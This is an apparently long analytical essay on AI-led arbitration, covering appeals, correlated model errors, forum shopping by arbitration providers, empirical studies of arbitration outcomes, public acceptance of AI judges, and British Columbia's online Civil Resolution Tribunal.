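In his example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000, and correcting a wrong decision is worth $250,000. The review shows whether the chance of success is 10% or 90%. For a case that starts with a 25% chance of success, a full appeal would bring an average benefit of $62,500, which is less than it costs. With a preliminary review, only about 19% of such cases go on to a full appeal. The average cost falls to $38,750 and the average benefit is about $42,200, so the case is worth hearing.

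### Scattered mistakes and identical ones

Shavell's argument applies differently when one AI model decides every case, because the model can repeat the same mistake across many cases. If many human arbitrators decide 10,000 cases and get 500 wrong, their mistakes may be unrelated. A single model with the same error rate could make one mistake 500 times, such as treating emailed approval for extra work as invalid even when the contract allows it.

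Both forums have an error rate of 5%, but the human arbitrators' mistakes hurt people on both sides, while the model's mistakes always hurt whoever did the extra work. Suppose 2% of the people who wrongly lost bring an appeal, and all of them succeed.

| | 500 scattered mistakes | 500 identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Successful appeals, on average | 10 | 10 |
| Mistakes the forum could find from one successful appeal | 1 | 500 |
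| Mistakes left if the forum corrects all it finds | 490 | 0 |

A single successful appeal could reveal the whole problem with the model. The forum could then fix the model and search its old cases for emailed approvals. If the 500 losing parties decide independently whether to appeal, the chance that none appeals is about one in 24,000.

But they may not be independent. If the model explains its mistake plausibly, all 500 may believe the explanation, and so may the human reviewers, especially if they see the same reasoning in case after case. The forum also has to recognise that a successful appeal has exposed a general fault, and not just correct one award.

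The AI Arbitrator's current rules allow only clerical corrections, so an arbitrator couldn't correct even the first award. The other 499 losers wouldn't hear about the fault unless someone told them. If the cases were spread evenly over a year, only about 125 of those losers would still be within the three-month limit for seeking annulment under federal law, and an ordinary legal mistake isn't a ground for annulment.

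Public courts don't usually reopen old judgments when a higher court corrects the law, but the correction is public, so people whose cases are still open can rely on it. A private forum could do better than a court if its rules required it to tell everyone affected about a correction and offer them a new decision.

### Whether a second AI could hear the appeal

For a small claim, the only affordable appeal may be to another AI. Running the same model again would add little, because it would probably repeat any systematic mistake. A different model is more useful only if it makes different mistakes.

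Suppose two models decide the same 10,000 cases, each with only two possible outcomes, and each model gets 500 wrong. The table compares a pair of models whose mistakes are independent with a pair that makes mostly the same mistakes. The figures are again illustrative.

| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first model is wrong | 475 | 95 |
| Only the second model is wrong | 475 | 95 |
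| Both are wrong | 25 | 405 |
| Cases in which they disagree | 950 | 190 |

If the second model's answer replaced the first's, the forum would still have 500 wrong decisions in either column, because the second model would introduce as many mistakes as it corrected. The second model is more useful for finding doubtful cases. If the two models' mistakes were independent, a person who reviewed the 950 disagreements could correct all but 25 of the first model's errors, but 405 would go unnoticed if the mistakes were mostly shared.

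The order of the models could also matter. In the experiment with two versions of Claude, almost every successful "appeal" from the older version to the newer one would have helped the platform.

Review by a second AI wouldn't currently count as an appeal under the Association's optional appeal rules, which require the appeal panel to consist of people, but a forum could write different rules. To serve the purpose Shavell describes, the second AI would have to consider the loser's particular objection, have access to the original evidence, and be able to change the result or pass the case to someone who can. A system that only rates the first award from one to ten would provide quality control but wouldn't meet these conditions.

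AI's most promising role may be in Shavell's preliminary review. If AI cut the cost of that step from $20,000 to almost nothing and sorted cases equally well, then by his figures even a case with a 15% chance of success would be worth reviewing. The average cost would be about $6,250 and the average benefit about $14,100. Only about one such case in 16 would go on to a full appeal before a person.

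That could make appeals affordable for many more people, though probably not for someone with a $400 claim. For that claimant, a second decision from a different AI would be better than no appeal. The forum would still have to publish the legal questions that came up if anyone else was to learn from the answers.

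## Provider incentives, secrecy and public accountability

A private forum depends on fees from the cases it receives, so it has an incentive to please whoever decides where cases go. This encourages fairness when both sides decide together, but if only one side decides, the forum may earn more by favouring that side.

### Forums that compete for cases

Even public courts can compete in this way, although judges don't earn a fee per case. In 2014, when American patent owners could sue in almost any federal court, more than a quarter of patent suits went to the Eastern District of Texas, which has no major city or technology company. Klerman and Reilly argue in *Forum Selling* (2016) that judges there bent procedure in patent owners' favour, probably for prestige and to help the local economy.

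They claim that, in general, competition between forums is very likely to be harmful when the claimant alone picks the forum, but may be good when both sides pick it. For example, two companies negotiating a contract both gain from naming a quick, neutral court.

Suppose two forums each charge $1,500 to hear a $20,000 claim. The first rules for claimants in 60% of cases, which is the correct share, and the second does so in 75%. A claimant can expect $3,000 more from the second forum, which is twice the fee, so the second would still be the better choice for the claimant even if the first charged nothing.

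It is harder to prove that competition has distorted decisions. By the end of 1996, a Delaware court was handling 87% of large American bankruptcies, and bankrupt companies usually chose their own court. Of the companies that reorganised there between 1991 and 1996, 54% failed again within five years, compared with 14% in courts outside Delaware and New York. Critics replied that weaker companies may have preferred Delaware because it was faster and cheaper.

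### The National Arbitration Forum

The National Arbitration Forum (NAF) was once the largest American provider of arbitration for debt collection. The House Domestic Policy Subcommittee's *Arbitration Abuse* (2009) reports that congressional staff reviewed hundreds of NAF files and found that creditors, not consumers, had brought virtually all of NAF's "consumer arbitrations".

In July 2009, Minnesota's attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued the National Arbitration Forum (NAF). She alleged that NAF had encouraged credit card companies to name it in their arbitration clauses, and that hedge funds with ties to a large debt collector owned a hidden stake in it, as ABA Journal's *Minn. AG Sues Credit Card Arbitration Company, Claims Hidden Industry Ties* reports. NAF denied the allegations but agreed within a week to stop handling consumer and employment cases, according to Ballard Spahr's *NAF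 Agrees To Exit Consumer Arbitration Business* (2009).

Consumers lost nearly 94% of NAF's credit card cases, according to Public Citizen's *Chamber Research Flawed; Empirical Studies Prove That Arbitration Harms Consumers* (2008). That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because many people don't respond to debt claims and would also lose by default in court. The House Oversight Committee (2012) called consumers' results in court "abysmal". The alleged ownership ties are more troubling, since nobody could have discovered them by reading an award. But the case settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

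Bland (2022), whose organisation challenges arbitration clauses in court, told a Senate committee that only a chance state investigation had stopped NAF and that similar abuse could easily happen again.

### Who picks the provider in domain-name disputes

NAF kept its other main business, deciding domain-name disputes. Under the UDRP, the trademark owner chooses the provider. If the case has a single panelist, the provider chooses that person.

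In *ICANN UDRP Study Raises Panelist Allocation Bias Concerns*, the law professor Michael Geist (2001) examined all 3,094 decisions up to July 2001. He found that trademark owners won 83% of the cases with one panelist but 60% of those with three, where the parties have more say over who sits. Critics said he should have separated the cases in which the holder of the address never responded. He did so in an update covering 4,332 decisions, *Domain Dispute Bias Goes From Bad to Worse* (Geist, 2002). The table shows how often the trademark owner won.

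| Provider | Holder responded | Holder didn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) | 70% | 92% |
| NAF | 69% | 98% |
| eResolution | 50% | 79% |

eResolution closed in late 2001, leaving the other two with about 95% of the market. Six panelists decided 56% of NAF's single-panelist cases, and the trademark owner won more than 95% of those. NAF also advertised its results. Klerman and Reilly note that ten of the eleven press releases it sent out in mid-2001 announced wins for trademark owners.

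The International Trademark Association objected that there is no reason to treat 50% as the correct win rate, and that trademark owners may choose a provider for its quality or reputation. Kesan and Gallo (2005), in *The Market for Private Dispute Resolution Services*, describe these objections and argue that speed explains the choice of provider better than bias does. Price doesn't seem to explain it, because WIPO was the most popular provider even though it charged $1,500 for a simple case, compared with NAF's $1,150.

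The association is right about the 50%, but Geist's argument rests mainly on the differences between providers. His comparison of panel sizes is weaker, because parties tend to ask for three panelists when they expect a close case.

There is now much more evidence. In *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices*, Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues (2026) used software to extract data from 90,153 decisions and examined how trademark owners' lawyers chose providers. Of 218 law firms and other representatives that moved all their cases from one provider to another, 62 moved straight after a loss. Trademark owners lose only about 8% of cases, so about 18 would be expected to move straight after a loss if losses had no influence on the decision.

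Another 291 representatives kept alternating between providers, and 169 of them were more likely to pick a provider where they had done well. Combining both groups, the study finds signs of forum shopping in 30% of all disputes. This is probably an upper limit, because the statistical model used past win rates to estimate which provider a representative would pick and so could have produced some of the correlation by chance.

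One possible remedy is to assign panelists in rotation. Experts in a review that WIPO ran with an association of domain-name investors (WIPO-ICA, 2025) could not agree on how providers should appoint panelists. Still, outsiders could investigate the problem, because ICANN requires providers to publish their decisions.

### Choosing arbitrators in securities cases

Letting both sides choose the arbitrator works well only if both know the candidates. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied about 5,000 disputes between American investors and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. FINRA, which regulates brokers, sends both sides a random list of arbitrators, and each side can strike some of the names. Brokerage firms reportedly keep private rankings to help them decide whom to strike.

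Suppose a firm and a customer choose an arbitrator for a $240,000 claim by each striking two names from a list of five. The five arbitrators would award 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the claim. If both sides know this, the firm strikes the two most generous and the customer strikes the two least generous, so the remaining arbitrator awards 40%, or $96,000. If only the firm knows, it strikes the same two, and the customer strikes two of the other three at random. The average award is then 30%, or $72,000, even though none of the arbitrators is corrupt.

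The real cases fit this pattern. Arbitrators who tended to favour the industry were 50% more likely to be chosen than those who tended to favour consumers. The mix of cases that firms face does not easily explain this, because FINRA draws the lists of potential arbitrators at random. The firms' advantage was smaller when the customer's lawyer specialised in arbitration.

Arbitrators are also paid only if the parties choose them. In the example, the arbitrator who would award 60% gets no work from informed firms, and so has a reason to become less generous. Egan and colleagues estimate that choosing arbitrators without either side's input would raise the average award by $60,000, and that 40% of the increase would come from arbitrators no longer competing to be chosen. They also estimate that doubling arbitrators' pay would lower awards by $45,000, because arbitrators would compete harder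 for the work. These amounts come from a model of how arbitrators behave, so they are less certain than the 50% difference.

### Companies that arbitrate often

Other researchers have asked whether repeat players win more. *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) analysed 3,945 employment cases at the American Arbitration Association that ended between 2003 and 2007. Arbitrators issued awards in 1,213 of them, and employees won 21.4% of those. EPI's *Comparison of outcomes of employment arbitration and litigation* compares these results with two samples of court trials.

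| | Arbitration | Court trials, sample 1 | Court trials, sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee wins | 21.4% | 36.4% | 57% |
| Median damages when the employee wins | $36,500 | $176,426 | $85,560 |
| Average time to trial or hearing | 362 days | 709 days | 723 days |

Indisputably's *New California Data on Employment Arbitration* reports earlier figures in which employees won 32% of cases against employers that appeared once and 13.9% against repeat players. Employees won 11.3% of cases when the employer had used the same arbitrator before.

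Horton and Chandrasekher (2015), in *After the Revolution*, studied about 5,000 consumer cases from 2009 to 2013 and found a similar advantage for companies that arbitrated frequently, which won more and paid less. Consumer Finance Monitor objected in *New empirical study of AAA arbitrations is a study in contradictions* (2015) that earlier researchers had found no such effect.

Researchers disagree about whether employers do better when they appear before the same arbitrator again. *Individual Employment Rights Arbitration in the United States*, which covers 2,802 awards, found that they do. Horton and Chandrasekher found that it made no difference in the employment cases they studied, of which employees won 18%, according to Disputing's *Employment Arbitration After the Revolution*. An advantage with a familiar arbitrator would suggest that arbitrators are influenced by wanting to be hired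 again. If the advantage comes only from arbitrating often, the reason may be that large companies have better lawyers.

Experience can help claimants too. In *Arbitration Nation*, a study of 40,775 cases at four providers, Chandrasekher and Horton (2019) found that law firms that often represent claimants in arbitration also do well. In several kinds of case, having such a firm affected the claimant's chances more than anything else. But this is little help to someone whose claim is too small to interest a lawyer.

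### Why the win rates are hard to compare

A company may also lose fewer arbitrations because it settles the claims it would lose. Suppose two employers each face 100 claims, 40 strong and 60 weak, and arbitrators decide every case correctly.

| | Occasional employer | Repeat player |
|---|---|---|
| Strong claims the employer settles | 10 | 30 |
| Claims that end in an award | 90 | 70 |
| Employee wins | 30 | 10 |
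| **Employee win rate** | **33%** | **14%** |

These rates are almost the same as the 32% and 13.9% in Colvin's earlier figures, even though no arbitrator in the example is biased. Settlement could therefore explain a gap of that size, but the example doesn't prove that it explains the real one.

Comparisons with court can also mislead because judges dismiss many weak claims before trial. If a judge dismissed 50 of the 60 weak claims and the employer settled 30 of the strong ones, 20 cases would reach trial and employees would win 10. Their win rate would be 50% instead of 14%, even though the claims were the same and the decisions equally accurate. EPI's *Misleading and biased research* points out that employers who fail to get a case dismissed often settle soon afterwards, and many successful claims therefore never reach a verdict.

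The Institute for Legal Reform (2020), a business lobby group, compared arbitration with lawsuits using 101,244 consumer disputes and describes arbitration as usually faster and cheaper. A witness in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Statement for the Record* argued that businesses win at least as often in comparable court cases. Researchers rarely see the evidence in either forum, however, so it is hard for either side of the debate to show that cases are comparable. FINRA's random lists are valuable because they avoid much of this problem.

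### What disclosure laws reveal

Colvin could do this research because California requires arbitration providers to publish data on consumer cases, including many employment cases. For each case, the provider lists the company, the type of dispute, the result, the amounts claimed and awarded, the arbitrator and the fees. The American Arbitration Association's reports covered cases from across the country, so the California law gave researchers national data.

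The law doesn't require providers to publish the evidence or the arbitrator's reasons. The data can therefore show that a company wins unusually often, but not whether it deserved to win. They also leave out disputes between two businesses, such as the one between the electrician and the contractor.

### The case for open hearings

Citizens can't learn from win rates what the law means in practice. The law professor Judith Resnik argues in *Diffusing Disputes* (2015) that the public has a right to watch decision-makers whose rulings the state enforces. When proceedings are closed, people can't judge the quality of those rulings or debate what the law should require. This argument is broader than the one about precedent, because even a case that creates no new rule can show voters that an existing rule works badly.

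Open courts have also helped businesses in this way. In the early 2000s, critics accused a few state courts of attracting class actions by favouring claimants. Congress held hearings and in 2005 passed a law that let companies move many of these cases to federal court. Klerman and Reilly say there was little rigorous research, but lawmakers could at least look at what the courts had done. They would have had much less to examine if the decisions had been confidential awards.

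People can have good reasons to want privacy, though. An employee may not want future employers to read about a harassment claim. In domain-name cases, someone who did nothing wrong can have their name permanently attached to an accusation, which is why the WIPO-ICA review discussed removing names. Two companies can settle a dispute in private without anyone calling it undemocratic, so it is fair to ask why they shouldn't choose a private decision-maker.

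The argument for secrecy is a good one when two companies negotiated their contract. It is weaker when a customer clicked to accept a clause, or when the winner asks a court to confirm the award and so relies on public power. Secrecy also favours the company, because it knows the results of all its past cases and the customer does not. Publishing awards with the company's name but not the customer's would protect the customer, who has the stronger claim to privacy.

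Defenders of private forums can also argue that courts are less open than they seem. In 1989 the US Supreme Court used the phrase "practical obscurity" for records that are technically public but scattered and hard to find. Default judgments also contain little reasoning. Domain-name decisions, by contrast, are free online, so a private forum can be more open than a court if it has to publish its decisions.

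### What changes when one model decides

If one AI model drafts every award, companies gain less from keeping private rankings of arbitrators. With the AI Arbitrator, they also can't strike a human reviewer for being generous. This is similar to selecting arbitrators without the parties' input, which Egan and colleagues expect would help consumers.

Companies still decide which provider to name in their contracts, so the provider has a reason to please them. A provider that wanted to favour companies once had to steer cases to particular people, which could leave a pattern like the one Geist found. With a single model, it could change the instructions or the training data and tilt every case slightly. An update could do the same by accident, as the experiment with two versions of Claude suggests.

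Small changes are hard to detect in ordinary caseloads. Suppose an update lowers customers' win rate from 50% to 47%. With 100 cases before and 100 after, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so the drop could not be distinguished from chance. With 10,000 test cases for each version, the margin falls to about 1.4 points, and the drop would be detectable.

A tester can have an AI model decide 10,000 test cases, which no human arbitrator could do. The tester can also give the model the same dispute twice and change only one detail, such as replacing the name of a frequent customer of the forum with that of an unknown company. A human arbitrator would remember the first version. AI therefore has the advantage of being easier to test, provided that someone independent can run the tests and repeat them after each update.

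The American Arbitration Association is now best placed to test the AI Arbitrator, but it also sells the service. Researchers can test OpenAI's public models, but not the Association's training and instructions, and the Resolution Simulator gives outsiders some access but can't reproduce a contested case. A state attorney general could seek the records in a lawsuit like Minnesota's, but would first need a reason to suspect a problem.

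The data that California requires arbitration providers to publish might eventually help if AI-led arbitration spreads to consumer disputes. But the law was written long before AI arbitrators existed, and it requires providers to name the arbitrator, not the model. A researcher could see hundreds of arbitrators' names without realising that the same model had drafted all their awards.

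## Whether people accept decisions made by machines

A marketplace can take money from a seller even if the seller thinks its refund decision is absurd. An electrician with an AI-drafted award against a contractor can't collect so easily, so the contractor's acceptance matters more. Acceptance is separate from whether a machine has the right to decide, and researchers have mostly measured it by asking people about imaginary judges.

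### Why losing parties accept a decision

The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews research by Tyler and others showing that litigants are more likely to accept a result if they believe the procedure was fair.

A fair procedure gives people a chance to speak, which may change the result and shows them that they count as members of the community. They value this chance even when what they say has little influence, but not if they think the hearing is a sham. Losing parties also want reasons for the decision, and they accept specific reasons more readily than vague ones.

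It isn't obvious that people can feel heard by software, but they do treat computers socially in some ways. For example, they rate a computer more kindly when they enter the rating on that same computer.

### A refund, a bail decision and a prison sentence

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran two experiments with American adults to test whether people accept decisions made by machines. In the first, in September 2020, 1,710 people each read one story about a man called John Smith, who always lost. Depending on the story, he was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera in an arbitration, denied bail, or given the longest possible sentence for manslaughter. The stories also varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether outsiders could follow how the decision was reached. The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants.

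The table shows how much each feature changed the average fairness rating, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Feature | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Understandable decision | +0.31 | +0.30 |

A hearing and an understandable decision together roughly make up for the algorithm's disadvantage when the human judge offers neither. But human judges gained at least as much from a hearing. In the second experiment, the algorithm's disadvantage was about 0.5 points when neither decider held a hearing and about 0.65 when both did, a difference that could be due to chance. So a hearing before an AI looks most promising where the realistic alternative is a person who decides from the papers alone.

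The kind of case mattered more than whether a human or an algorithm decided it. In the first experiment, the human arbitrator who refused the refund scored about 3.6, while the algorithm that denied bail scored 4.2. Participants may have disliked compulsory arbitration, or they may have thought that John was right about the camera.

Chen and colleagues also estimated why people rated the algorithm as less fair. In the second experiment, doubts about its accuracy explained 29% of the gap, and doubts about its thoroughness explained 27%. Doubts that it understood John's perspective explained 12%, and doubts that he had a voice explained only 2%. These estimates rest on strong assumptions, but they suggest that proof of accuracy could narrow the gap. A forum's assurances may not be enough, because participants doubted the algorithm even though the story described it as highly accurate.

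In these experiments, an "understandable" decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could change a fact and see whether the result changed. A language model can write clear reasons without giving the parties a way to test its decision like this, so people wouldn't necessarily respond as favorably to its awards.

*Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) instead tested written reasons for decisions by public authorities. Reasons tailored to the individual raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, and closed much of the gap. In the earlier experiments, humans and algorithms benefited about equally. The results may differ because the studies tested different kinds of explanation.

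The finding is encouraging for AI-led arbitration, since AI can tailor reasons to each case very cheaply. It is also a little worrying, because tailored reasons could make a wrong award easier to accept. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) connects the right to an explanation with the ability to contest a decision. On that view, the contractor needs both reasons that help to find a mistake and a way to get it corrected.

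### Trust and willingness to use an AI court

In *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (2022), Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues asked Americans to imagine that they and their partner had agreed to divorce. Some read that an experienced judge would handle the case, and others that an AI system would. The first experiment had 608 participants. The second had 1,214 and produced similar results, which the table shows.

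| Average rating | Human judge | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 9) | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| Willingness to submit the case (1 to 11) | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| Speed (1 to 9) | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Expense (1 to 9) | 5.5 | 4.3 |

Participants expected the AI judge to be faster and cheaper than the human judge, but they trusted it less, by 0.53 standard deviations, and were much less willing to submit a case to it, by 1.04. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random participant considering the human judge would report more trust than one considering the AI judge about 65% of the time, and more willingness about 77% of the time. A survey that measured only trust would therefore understate people's reluctance to use an AI judge.

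Details such as a partner's mental health problems reduced trust in the AI judge further, but technical details about mortgages and inheritance did not. A dispute over wiring may therefore suit an AI decision-maker better than a family dispute would.

Other studies are more favourable to AI. Yalcin and colleagues cite work by Natali Helberger and others in which people sometimes considered automated decision-makers fairer than humans. They also cite Ayelet Sela, who questioned people after an online procedure. Sela's participants thought the procedure was fair when software acted as a mediator, but not when it acted as an arbitrator.

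A survey in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) hints at the same distinction between help and a ruling. Respondents gave an average of 3.28 out of 5 when asked whether the benefits of AI in mediation outweigh the risks, and 2.92 when asked whether AI recommendations are fair, trustworthy and unbiased. Both averages are close to the middle of the scale, so neither shows strong feelings.

Researchers are also starting to test current language models in simulated disputes. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares them with novice human mediators in a quarrel over whether a seller sent the wrong jersey. But mediators can't impose a result, so even great success at mediation wouldn't show that people will accept losing to an AI arbitrator.

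### When a human reviews the decision

Adding a human reviewer seems to remove most of people's resistance to decisions made by machines. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, who rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants rated an algorithm as less fair than a human, but the gap disappeared overall when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the review was minimal.

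*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), an online experiment with 264 people, also found that participants saw decisions made by a human and AI together much as they saw decisions made by a human alone. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference, but the larger study had similar results.

This is good for the AI Arbitrator's business but less reassuring for the parties, because a brief review is the most likely to miss mistakes. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes people accept a flawed algorithm. Public acceptance therefore gives a forum no reason to pay for careful review.

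The results also varied between groups. Human review fully closed the gap for White and conservative participants, but only partly for Black liberals. However, NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, which describes a talk on this research, reports that Black participants saw a smaller gap between human and robot courts to begin with. A 2024 American study, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), also found that racial and ethnic minorities were more open to AI judges than the majority was. Perhaps people who trust human courts less think they have less to lose from AI, and are less reassured by a human reviewer. Yalcin and colleagues suggest that something similar might happen in countries where people distrust the courts.

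### Opinions, choices and compliance

Someone can dislike the idea of an AI judge and still use one. The participants in the divorce study didn't have to pay a court fee or wait 41 weeks for a small claims trial. A person with a £400 claim might prefer a human judge but choose AI because they would otherwise drop the claim.

Reluctance matters more when both sides have to agree. As an illustration, if 40% of people would accept an AI arbitrator and the two sides decide independently, both will accept in only 16% of disputes. At 60%, both will accept in 36%. In practice, the side that expects to lose may refuse any arbitrator, human or AI. People who opt in are also unusually willing, so their satisfaction wouldn't show how everyone else would react to a compulsory system.

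People's compliance with a decision doesn't always show whether they think it is fair. A contractor who thinks an award is unfair may pay anyway to avoid a court case, or may think the procedure was fair but have no money to pay. There is little evidence from people who have actually lost a dispute decided by AI. Platforms that transfer the money themselves can't provide much, because the loser has no chance to refuse.

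An arbitration provider could test whether people accept decisions made by machines by randomly assigning willing parties to a human arbitrator or an AI-led procedure, then recording how many losing parties pay within 30 days and how many go to court. This would measure acceptance better than another survey about a hypothetical person.

### Volokh's case for AI judges

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that people should judge an AI judge by its opinions rather than by how it produces them. He proposes a contest in which AI and, say, ten average human judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts reads them without knowing who wrote which. If the AI's opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do, the AI is good enough. For disputed facts, he proposes a separate test that uses cases in which the testers already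 know the truth.

He compares dropping human review with promoting a junior lawyer. Partners check a junior's work until they trust the junior's judgment, then no longer check every document. On this view, human review is a stage of training that would end once an AI proved reliable.

Volokh thinks arbitration is a good place to start, because the parties can consent. A consumer group and a business group could agree on a set of test cases and approve an AI that decides them acceptably. This could address the worry that arbitrators favour repeat players, as long as the groups rerun the test whenever the model changes.

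Persuasion is a questionable standard, though. Volokh asks how anyone could say that a judge who keeps persuading them is bad at judging. One answer is that AI may be able to write an equally persuasive opinion for the other side. Half the panel should read the best opinion for one result, and half should read the best opinion for the other. If both halves are convinced, their agreement with what they read is weak evidence of who should have won.

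Some critics say that AI can't really follow a rule, because it hasn't lived among the people who give the rule its meaning. Volokh replies that this doesn't matter if the AI's opinions fit the rules better than a human judge's do. His reply is convincing for two companies that want their contract applied correctly. They have little reason to reject a more accurate ruling because the AI lacks that experience.

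Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a new country in 2030 that uses a state-run AI to apply its laws. He argues that textualists, who think judges should simply apply the words of a law, have to welcome it. The AI could also give advice in advance. Similarly, the electrician could ask, before starting the extra wiring, whether an email is enough approval. The advice would be reliable only if the same version of the model later decided the dispute.

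### What automated justice might displace

Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, worry that AI would change what people want from the law. They contrast "codified justice", which applies standard rules equally to everyone, with "equitable justice", which leaves room for moral judgment in the individual case. AI is efficient and looks impartial, so using it would encourage a shift towards codified justice.

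They give the example of a law under which a killing is murder only if the killer had a "malignant heart". If AI handles the measurable parts of a case well, having people judge whether the killer had a malignant heart may start to look like a waste of time. Lawmakers could then redefine murder so that AI can decide the whole case. An interview in *The future of social ordering* (2020) quotes their broader concern that automated decisions tend to be "incomprehensible, data-based, alienating, and disillusioning".

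Greater accuracy doesn't answer this objection and may even strengthen it, because the better AI becomes at applying fixed rules, the more tempting it is to use them to replace rules that leave room for discretion. Measuring accuracy also doesn't determine how much discretion the law should allow.

The objection is much weaker in a private forum that both sides freely chose. Suppose a contract requires an electrician to claim for extra work within 30 days, and the electrician, who has been in hospital, claims on day 31. A lenient arbitrator might excuse the delay, while an AI might not. Two companies could sensibly prefer the strict approach because it is predictable and their choice affects nobody else. But if businesses start writing standard terms to suit AI, the strict approach will also apply to customers who never chose it.

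### Whether only a person may judge another

The most fundamental objection is that only an accountable person may exercise judgment over another. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller defined adjudication by the right it gives people to present evidence and reasoned arguments. If a machine can't respond to reasons, it can't offer that right. Jeremy Waldron, another philosopher, thinks legal procedure respects people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) cites other critics who defend "role-reversible" judgment, in which the judge could also be the one on trial.

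Surveys can't refute these arguments, even if ordinary people care more about accuracy. According to Hietsch in *The Ethical Case for Algorithmic Adjudication*, the law professor Aziz Huq rejects an absolute right to a human decision. He also points out that human judges' discretion has done great social harm.

Legal texts don't give a clear answer either. *Why a Human Court?* lists the elements of a fair trial that human rights treaties share, such as a public hearing, a decision within a reasonable time, and an independent and impartial court. AI might provide a quick decision more easily than people can. It is harder to say whether the word "court" implies human judges.

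The objection to letting machines decide disputes is much weaker when two companies choose a private automated forum, because they gave the decision its authority themselves. It is somewhat stronger when the winner asks a court to confirm the award, because the state then enforces a judgment that no person made. It applies fully when a shopper's only consent was to a contract that almost nobody reads.

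Human arbitrators usually decide in private and without appeal, so having a human sign the decision isn't enough to provide the accountability that critics of automated decisions want. A named arbitrator can at least lose future work over a bad award, and the company that runs an AI could face similar consequences.

The objection that AI has no right to decide disputes, unlike the complaint about mistakes, would still apply if AI were more accurate than human arbitrators. A stranger who correctly works out who should win a dispute still has no right to impose the answer. But if human arbitrators got 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and AI got 40 wrong, always requiring a human to decide would mean 60 more wrong decisions.

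A right that people could waive would avoid much of that cost. The two companies could choose AI, and the shopper could insist on a person. The shopper would be protected only if the waiver came after the dispute began and there was a human forum the shopper could afford.

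## How public courts are moving online and using AI

People who can't afford a human decision gain little from a right to insist on one. Since 2016, the Canadian province of British Columbia has tried to make human decisions affordable through the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a public body that works almost entirely online.

### British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal

The tribunal hears small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, disputes in condominium buildings, and a few other kinds of case. Its authority comes from a statute, so it doesn't need the other side's agreement as an arbitrator would. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* sets out how most disputes proceed:

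1. The claimant answers questions in the Solution Explorer, a free and anonymous tool that explains the law, offers template letters and supplies the right claim form.
2. Once the other side has responded, the two can negotiate on a confidential online platform.
3. If they don't settle, a case manager tries to help them agree. The tribunal can turn an agreement into an enforceable order.
4. If they still disagree, they upload their evidence and arguments, and a tribunal member decides. Members are people whom the province appoints for up to five years. They usually decide from the documents, but can hold a video hearing.
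5. The loser can ask the province's Supreme Court to review the decision.

People used the Solution Explorer 35,146 times in the year to March 2025, and only a quarter of those uses led to a claim. The tribunal takes this as a sign that many people solved their problems themselves. Some probably did, but the tool is anonymous, so nobody knows how many gave up.

The table shows how small claims ended in that year and in a single month of 2026, for which the Civil Resolution Tribunal has published figures. (The percentages are calculated from its counts.)

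| Outcome of small claims | Year to March 2025 | One month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or settled | 47% | 46% |
| Default or breach of the tribunal's rules | 22% | 35% |
| Final decision | 23% | 19% |
| Tribunal refused the claim | 8% | none |

In the 2026 month, claimants withdrew 232 small claims, while the tribunal recorded only 22 as resolved by agreement. Many people withdraw because they have settled privately, but others may have lost patience, so the first row isn't a settlement rate.

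The tribunal's best result is that defaults fell from 39% of small claims in 2018/19 to 22% in 2024/25, but withdrawals also make this fall hard to interpret. A claimant who gives up can't win by default, so more withdrawals would lower the default rate even if respondents were no more likely to take part. With withdrawals, settlements and refusals excluded, defaults still fell from 63% of small-claims decisions before April 2022 to 49% in 2024/25. That is far below the 94% of county court judgments in England and Wales that are defaults, though companies file many of those claims in bulk. But the tribunal's share was back up to 65% in the 2026 month.

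### Delay, cost and user ratings

The tribunal's average dispute took 150 days in 2022/23 and 277 days two years later. In *CRT Wait Times and What You Can Do*, its chair, Shelley Lopez, says a typical small claim that goes to a final decision can take about two years, including about six months waiting for a tribunal member after both sides have submitted everything. In England and Wales, the median small claim that reached trial in spring 2026 took 41 weeks. The tribunal and court figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that going online doesn't necessarily make a forum fast.

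The delay comes mainly from demand. New disputes rose by 66% in three years, and the province's funding didn't keep up. In one month of 2026, the tribunal received 906 disputes, closed 848 and had 9,874 open at the end. Closing 7% more would have stopped the backlog from growing. If filings rose by another 13%, as they did in 2024/25, the tribunal would have to close 21% more than it did that month to keep the backlog from growing.

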